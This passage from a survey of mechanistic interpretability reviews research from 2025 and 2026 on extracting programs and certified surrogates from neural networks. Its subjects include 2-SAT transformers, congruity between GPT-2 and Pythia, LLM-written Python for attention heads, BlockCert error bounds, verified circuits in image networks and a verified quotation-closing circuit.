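The prefix checks are needed even when every component passes its own checks, because errors in different steps can add up. If each of 20 steps is wrong on 5 percent of inputs, and no two steps fail on the same input, the whole chain can be wrong on every input. Palumbo and colleagues note that the best-known earlier study of modular addition, by Nanda and colleagues, had evidence resembling the two component requirements but none for the prefixes.

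Palumbo and colleagues' own test case is a transformer with two blocks that solves the logic problem 2-SAT. Each input is a formula of ten clauses over up to five variables, and the network has to determine whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes all the clauses true. For example, the shorter formula (x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂) is satisfiable, because both clauses are true when x₀ is true and the other two variables are false. Palumbo and colleagues generated a million satisfiable and a million unsatisfiable formulas and trained the network on 60 percent of them.

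They found from the first block's attention patterns that it parses the formula into clauses. Those patterns weren't enough to explain the second block, so they fitted decision trees to it, much as VIPER does for controllers. The resulting program tries different assignments, of which there are only 32 for five variables, and tests whether one satisfies the clauses. A textbook 2-SAT algorithm instead follows implications (if x₀ is false, then x₁ must be true), which is much faster on large formulas. Both methods are correct on every formula, so comparing outputs can't show which one the network uses. The first two axioms can distinguish them because the methods produce different intermediate values.

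All four requirements are statistical, and anyone can check them on unlabelled test inputs, as with match accuracy. Palumbo and colleagues regard the axioms as necessary for a valid interpretation but possibly not sufficient. Whoever proposes an interpretation also has to supply a new α and γ for each network.

### When two networks share an interpretation

A valid program for one network is more useful if it also explains others. Huang and colleagues extracted the same program from all ten of their networks for finding the most frequent letter. Pruning left seven different sets of connections in these networks, because different heads or layers can perform the same operation. However, a single network can change its algorithm during training without changing its accuracy. While learning to copy strings without repeated pairs, one of their networks first matched two preceding symbols with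 two separate selects. After more training, it combined three symbols into one variable in an MLP.

Huang and colleagues could compare these networks because they had a program for each. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two networks share an interpretation without finding out what it is. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

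Nobody can list all those networks, so Sun and Toneva use variants. Their algorithm makes a variant of one network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task, which should leave the interpretation intact. It then tests whether the variant's activations are closer to the original's or to the second network's, measuring closeness by how well a linear transformation can turn one set of activations into the other. If the two networks share an interpretation, each outcome should occur about half the time, and the score, called congruity, is near 1. If the variant is always closer to its original, the score is 0.

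To test the method on networks with known algorithms, they wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the list first, and two count duplicates. They turned each program into 100 transformers with different designs and weights, all at least 96 percent accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same program. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so congruity also reflects how similar two algorithms are.

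Sun and Toneva then compared pretrained language models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, on a narrow task. The model reads an unfinished sentence in which John and Mary visit a shop and John hands someone a drink, and it has to name Mary as the recipient. Earlier studies had found one mechanism for this in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models of all sizes. The congruity scores were consistent with those findings, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva conclude that, for this task, interpreting a Pythia model with 160 million parameters would be enough to understand one with 2.8 billion. But two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly close to GPT-2 models, which Sun and Toneva can't explain. The method also requires knowing beforehand which components matter for the task, and finding them is a good part of the work of interpreting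 a network.

A proof about one network doesn't necessarily apply to another with the same interpretation. Two of the permutation networks can implement the same RASP program and each be wrong on up to 4 percent of lists. Their errors can fall on different lists, so the networks could disagree on as many as 8 percent, and a theorem about the shared program would not be true of either network.

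## Extraction and certificates for pretrained language models, 2025 and 2026

Most of the programs extracted so far came from networks trained on a single artificial task. A pretrained language model learns from ordinary text and has to handle many tasks at once. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang and colleagues leave open whether such a model also contains short programs, perhaps one for each subtask. The attempts of 2025 and 2026 work on pieces of a model: the pattern of one attention head, one block of layers, or a small circuit.

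### Attention patterns as Python

For a sentence of n tokens (words or word fragments), an attention head's matrices Q and K produce a table with n rows and n columns, in which each row shows how one position divides its attention. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write Python functions that predict this table from the text of the sentence alone. They worked through each head in four steps:

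1. They ran the model under study on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and recorded the head's attention tables.
2. They kept the strongest 2.5 percent of the attention weights and listed them in a prompt as pairs of tokens with a weight for each pair.
3. A second language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, wrote a function to reproduce the pattern. The function could use standard libraries for arithmetic and grammar.
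4. The second model saw the sentences on which its function did best and worst, and revised it once. Hayes and colleagues kept the better version.

They did this for all 1,664 heads of four models: BERT-base and GPT-2 small with 144 heads each, TinyLlama with 704, and a three-billion-parameter Llama model with 672. The library cost about $150 in language model fees.

To score a program, they compare its table Â with the head's table A, entry by entry:

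IoU = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

The score, called intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect copy. Every row of both tables adds up to 1, so a program that puts a share m of the attention in the right places scores m/(2 − m). A score of 70 percent therefore means that about 82 percent of the attention is in the right places.

The main text gives average scores of 69 percent for GPT-2, 74 percent for TinyLlama and 79 percent for Llama. An appendix gives lower averages of 61 percent for GPT-2 and 67 percent for TinyLlama, and the abstract gives a median of up to 70 percent. These figures imply that, on average, roughly 12 to 24 percent of the attention is in the wrong place. The fit is much worse for BERT, whose heads can also attend to later words.

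These scores are for the best program in the library, which is rarely the one written for that head. A program written for another head fitted better in 95.8 percent of cases in GPT-2 and 99.9 percent in TinyLlama. In TinyLlama, the programs written for each head scored only 28 percent on average. The language model that wrote the programs was therefore not very good at inferring a rule from a head's recorded attention, and most of the success comes from searching a large set of plausible patterns. Many of those patterns are simple. For example, a substantial share of GPT-2's heads match programs that attend mainly to the first token.

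### What happens when programs replace heads

A program that predicts attention can also run inside the model. Hayes and colleagues replaced each chosen head's table with the program's, starting with the best-scoring heads, and ran the rest of the model as usual. They measured the effect on perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions of text get worse. A perplexity of 20 is as bad as choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. They report that replacing a quarter of the heads in GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama raised perplexity by an average of as little as 16 percent.

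Whether that increase in perplexity is small depends on how much the replaced heads contributed, which can be tested by deleting them instead. In GPT-2 and Llama, deleting the heads raised perplexity more than replacing them with programs did at every level tested. In TinyLlama, there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads were replaced or deleted. Hayes and colleagues explain that many of the heads that programs fit best are attention sinks, which put nearly all their attention on the first token and contribute almost nothing. Deleting such a head therefore affects the model about as little as replacing it with an accurate program.

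The results on question-answering tests have the same weakness. Accuracy held up on six benchmarks with 30 to 40 percent of the heads replaced, and Hayes and colleagues conclude that the programs can almost completely capture what those heads do. But deleting heads preserved accuracy nearly as well as replacing them until about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's were gone, so for those two models the benchmark results aren't evidence that the programs captured anything. There is better evidence from replacing heads with programs of the wrong type, which raised perplexity by more than 1,000 percent by the time 5 to 10 percent of heads had been replaced. Where a head attends therefore clearly matters, even when the model can do without that head.

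The programs also cover only a small part of a model. They replace a head's Q and K matrices but leave all the MLPs and the head's V and O matrices, which determine what it copies, as trained. In GPT-2 small, the Q and K matrices of all 144 heads hold about 14 million of the model's 124 million weights, so replacing a quarter of the heads removes about 3 percent of the weights. Each program takes only the raw sentence as input, while the head it replaces takes the output of earlier layers, so some heads may have no accurate program of this kind.

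Hayes and colleagues describe executable programs as formally verifiable but prove no properties of their own programs. A simple property, such as never attending to later tokens, would be easy to prove for many of them. Other properties may be harder to prove because the programs can call spaCy, a language-processing library whose standard parsers are trained neural networks.

### Certificates for copied blocks

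*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) works with whole blocks and a theorem about how their errors combine. A block is one attention layer and the MLP that follows it, and TinyLlama has 22 of them. For each block, BlockCert produces a surrogate, a second implementation of the block that a short Python interpreter can run. It also produces a certificate, a file that lets a third party recheck a stated claim about the extraction. The certificate identifies the model and the prompts, records how far the surrogate's outputs were from the block's, and contains cryptographic hashes of the weight files so that nobody can swap them unnoticed. A separate tool reruns the comparison and checks that the numbers and hashes match.

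The surrogate could in principle be a simplified block, but in all of the experiments Andric copied the original weights into the new format without fitting or pruning. The positional tables and attention masks came from a recorded run. The surrogates are no shorter or easier to read than the original blocks, and the only errors left are numerical differences between two implementations of the same arithmetic. *BlockCert* acknowledges that explicit weights don't by themselves have a meaning people can understand.

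A block counts as certified if the surrogate's output is within 0.01 of the original for at least 94 percent of tokens, and if replacing the block leaves the prediction loss nearly unchanged on tokens that account for at least 90 percent of the total. Andric tested this on GPT-2 small, TinyLlama and three blocks of Llama-3.2-3B. On TinyLlama's harder test set, which has ten prompts and 251 tokens in all, the worst block was within 0.01 for 94.5 percent of tokens. As expected, a TinyLlama assembled entirely from copied blocks had the same perplexity as the original to within 0.00006.

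As George and colleagues pointed out, converting a network from one form to another can change what it computes. The certificates are useful because they record how much it changed on particular prompts, but they are reproducible measurements, which Andric distinguishes from proofs.

### How the error bound grows

The proof in *BlockCert* concerns what happens when small errors pass through many blocks. Suppose that each surrogate block differs from the original by at most εᵢ on every possible input. Suppose also that no block stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a factor Lᵢ, called its Lipschitz constant. Let eᵢ be the difference between the two models' activations before block i. It grows by the same rule as the error in the crosscoder proofs described earlier:

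eᵢ₊₁ ≤ Lᵢ · eᵢ + εᵢ

Applying this to each block in turn shows that the final difference is at most the sum of the block errors, each multiplied by the constants of all later blocks. Andric proved this theorem in Lean for any blocks that satisfy the two assumptions.

Say each of 22 blocks has an error of 0.001. If no block stretches distances, so that every L is 1, the total is at most 0.022. With L = 1.1 it is about 0.07. With L = 2, the bound goes from 0.001 after one block to 0.003, 0.007 and 0.015, more than doubling each time. After 22 blocks it is

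0.001 × (2²² − 1) ≈ 4,194

The constants that Andric obtained for TinyLlama are far larger than 2. For the five blocks in the published table, they lie between about 160,000 and 600,000:

| Block | Largest measured error | Upper bound on stretching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0020 | 600,000 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 210,000 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 180,000 |
| 15 | 0.024 | 160,000 |
| 20 | 0.041 | 490,000 |

If all 22 blocks had the smallest of these constants, the first block's error alone would add more than 10¹⁰⁶ to the bound. The largest difference Andric measured, in a TinyLlama with some blocks replaced, was about 2.13.

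Another experiment in *BlockCert* shows how loose these constants are. Andric reduced the MLP in block 15 to a third of its strength to see whether the model would refuse more harmful requests, and it refused 3 of 12 instead of none. The change altered that block's output by up to 4.26 and the final hidden state by up to 42.23, so the six remaining blocks amplified it about tenfold. Six blocks with a constant of 160,000 each would allow amplification by a factor of about 10³¹.

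Neither of the theorem's assumptions has been proved for TinyLlama. The theorem requires error bounds for every input, but Andric measured the errors only on recorded prompts. A verifier bounded the stretching by the MLPs, but only within a small region.

Measured errors would be enough to apply the theorem to the recorded prompts, because the proof uses each block's error only at the activations that the original model produces. But anyone can run both models on those prompts and compare the results without a theorem. The theorem would become useful with simplified blocks, error bounds proven for a whole region of inputs, and constants close to 1.

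### Circuits with proven agreement

Hadad and colleagues prove error bounds for whole regions of inputs, but on much smaller networks that classify images. Their circuits are the sets of neurons or image filters that remain after the rest are fixed at constant values. This is called patching, and the constant is usually zero or the neuron's average value.

They prove three kinds of property. The first, input robustness, described at the start, means agreement with the full network within a tolerance δ for every image in small regions around a few chosen images. The second, patching robustness, addresses the arbitrary choice of constants for the deleted neurons. The input is exactly one of the chosen images, but the deleted neurons may take any values that some nearby image would give them, and the output must still stay within δ of the full network's.

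The third property is minimality, which comes in several strengths. To find a circuit, the simplest algorithm starts with the full network and tries to delete each neuron in turn. It makes a deletion permanent only if the verifier proves that the smaller circuit still agrees with the network. This can stop too early. Consider a network that computes

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x

for x between 0 and 1. Deleting any one of the three terms changes the output, so the algorithm keeps them all. Yet deleting the first two together changes nothing, because they cancel. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the circuit has to satisfy both kinds of robustness at once, over suitably matched regions. Under that condition, adding neurons to a valid circuit never makes it invalid, and the algorithm ends with a circuit that contains no smaller valid one. A smaller valid circuit made of other neurons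 may still exist, and a slower algorithm gives a lower limit on its size.

Their smallest fully connected network recognises handwritten digits. It has 10,479 weights and three layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons. Each circuit covers the surroundings of three images of the same digit, and δ is 2.0 for the score of the correct digit. For comparison, they also found circuits by checking agreement only at the three images themselves:

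| Largest change to each pixel | Neurons in the proven circuit, out of 34 | Time to find it | Unproven circuits that hold for the whole region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 14.5 | 11 minutes | 46% |
| 0.01 | 15.8 | 10 minutes | 19% |
| 0.05 | 28.8 | 28 minutes | 0% |

The unproven circuits took a fraction of a second to find and had about 12.6 neurons, but they usually failed somewhere within a radius of 0.01. The circuits proven not to fail within that radius had three more neurons on average. At a radius of 0.05, the proven circuits contained most of the network, so they explained little.

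The other networks have 8, 48 and 72 filters. The largest, a small image classifier, took about 50 minutes per circuit. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) groups this work with the accuracy bounds of Gross and colleagues and attributes their use of small models to the difficulty of scaling verification and proof techniques to modern transformers.

### Why a verified circuit is not yet a program

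A circuit is the original network with parts removed. The remaining neurons keep their trained weights, and nothing identifies what any of them represents. Extracting a program from a circuit would still require finding variables in the activations and a rule that updates them, as MIPS did for the adder. The proof of agreement would cover only the step from network to circuit, so the step from circuit to program would need its own proof.

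Each digit circuit is also specific to one group of three images, and a different group gives a different circuit. A program for reading digits would have to work for every group. Agreement within δ doesn't guarantee the same answer either, because the score of the correct digit can change by up to 2.0 and fall below another digit's. Hadad and colleagues also proved that circuits can meet a stricter criterion, which requires the correct digit to keep scoring higher than the runner-up.

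| | What was extracted | What was proven | Over which inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and colleagues | Python for attention patterns in four language models | nothing | tests on unseen stories and six benchmarks |
| Andric | copies of blocks from three language models | a theorem about how errors combine, if its assumptions hold | every input in the theorem, but a few recorded prompts for the measured errors |
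| Hadad and colleagues | circuits in small image networks | agreement with the network within δ | small regions around chosen images |

Only the first row contains readable code, and only the last row contains a proven bound relating an extracted object to the trained network. Two papers from 2026 combine parts of these results for language models.

### Bounds for one layer of a language model

The neurons in a language model's MLPs respond to many unrelated things, so researchers often study a replacement network instead. Two common kinds, both related to the crosscoder, are the transcoder, which reproduces the output of one MLP from a list of features, and the sparse autoencoder, which does the same for the residual stream at one layer. People give the features labels such as "growing a pathogen" and read the labels as a description of what the model is computing.

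Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how stable those descriptions are. They replaced a single word with a synonym, compared the 20 strongest features before and after, and measured overlap as the share of all features in either set that appear in both. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoders, the overlap was 27 percent in the worst layer. When another model rephrased the sentence, the overlap was 5 percent. Part of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction for 21 percent of the single-synonym substitutions.

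They then used a verifier to bound the error of the replacement networks over a region, much as Hadad and colleagues do for circuits. For a transcoder, the error is the difference between its output and the MLP's. The region contains the activations produced by variants of one sentence and everything between them. At layer 1 of GPT-2, they could prove that the sparse autoencoder's error stays below 1 in every coordinate, which is about as much as swapping in synonyms changes the residual stream. The bounds were larger in later layers, arguably too large for the features to mean much. A search for bad inputs also found larger actual errors in those layers, so loose proofs are not the main reason for the larger bounds.

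Training the replacement network with the verifier's bound as part of its objective cut the proven bound by about 90 percent for the sparse autoencoder at layer 6, and fewer features were active at a time. But of the 20 strongest features for a sentence, only two or three provably stayed among the strongest for every variant.

These bounds are proven for layers of a real language model, but they don't combine into a bound for the whole model. Verifiers can't yet propagate a region of inputs through all the layers, so Ladner and Althoff build a new region at each layer from recorded activations. There is no proof that the activations for other variants of the sentence stay inside these regions. The transcoder is also still a neural network, with thousands of features, rather than code.

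### A program inside a model the size of GPT-2

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) presents the closest thing to a verified program in a language model. The task is to close a quotation with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. Somani first tried to find and verify a circuit for this in a trained model, but failed. Somani instead changed the model until it contained a circuit that a solver could handle.

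The model is the size of GPT-2 small and was trained on ordinary web text. Sparsemax, which gives most positions exactly zero attention, replaces softmax, and a variant of the ReLU replaces GPT-2's smooth activation function. Somani then removed layer normalisation by further training, which raised the prediction loss by only 0.0087. With all these changes, the loss was 3.206, compared with 3.134 for an ordinary GPT-2 trained on the same data.

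Next, short programs replaced selected attention heads. As in the work of Hayes and colleagues, the program computes where a head attends from the tokens and their positions, while trained matrices still determine what the head copies. The programs are written in a language much more restricted than Python, so a solver can analyze them.

Putting a program into a network doesn't ensure that the network uses it. Somani installed programs in a test model with about 8,000 weights, then trained the whole model to recover its accuracy. This worked, but the computation had moved elsewhere, and deleting the programs made no difference. In the larger model, Somani froze every other weight and trained only the matrices that carry a program's output. Deleting the programs then removes the effect of this training entirely, so the training can't have built a way around them, though a route that existed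 before could still be there.

The resulting circuit has three connections. It runs from the token embeddings through the first MLP to one program head, and from there to the scores for the two quotation marks. On a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, Somani verified that:

- the circuit chooses the same mark as a short reference program on every prompt;
- changes that shouldn't matter to the task don't affect its choice;
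- each of the three connections is necessary, since deleting it changes the answer on 640 prompts;
- the choice stays the same if every number in the final residual stream shifts by up to 0.01.

The last property covers infinitely many cases but takes only a short calculation. Suppose the right mark's score exceeds the other's by m. Each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, so shifting every number by at most ε can reduce m by at most ε times the sum of the absolute differences between the two marks' weights. Dividing m by that sum gives the largest safe shift, and the smallest such value on any prompt was 0.01515. The complete set of checks took 67 seconds. It used exact fractions, so the result applies to the deployed model only up to rounding.

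The proof of the first property is a specification proof about the circuit, with the reference program as the specification. It checks the 1,280 listed prompts one at a time, so running the circuit on all of them would give the same assurance apart from rounding. The proof does not cover other prompts, and the solver found one on which the circuit fails. It also does not show that the full model closes quotations in this way, because Somani verified a circuit built for the purpose, not the one that training produced.

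Somani also tried the task of choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket, which needs the same algorithm with different symbols. Small circuits came close to perfect accuracy on new prompts, but the only circuit that made no mistakes kept all 144 attention heads.
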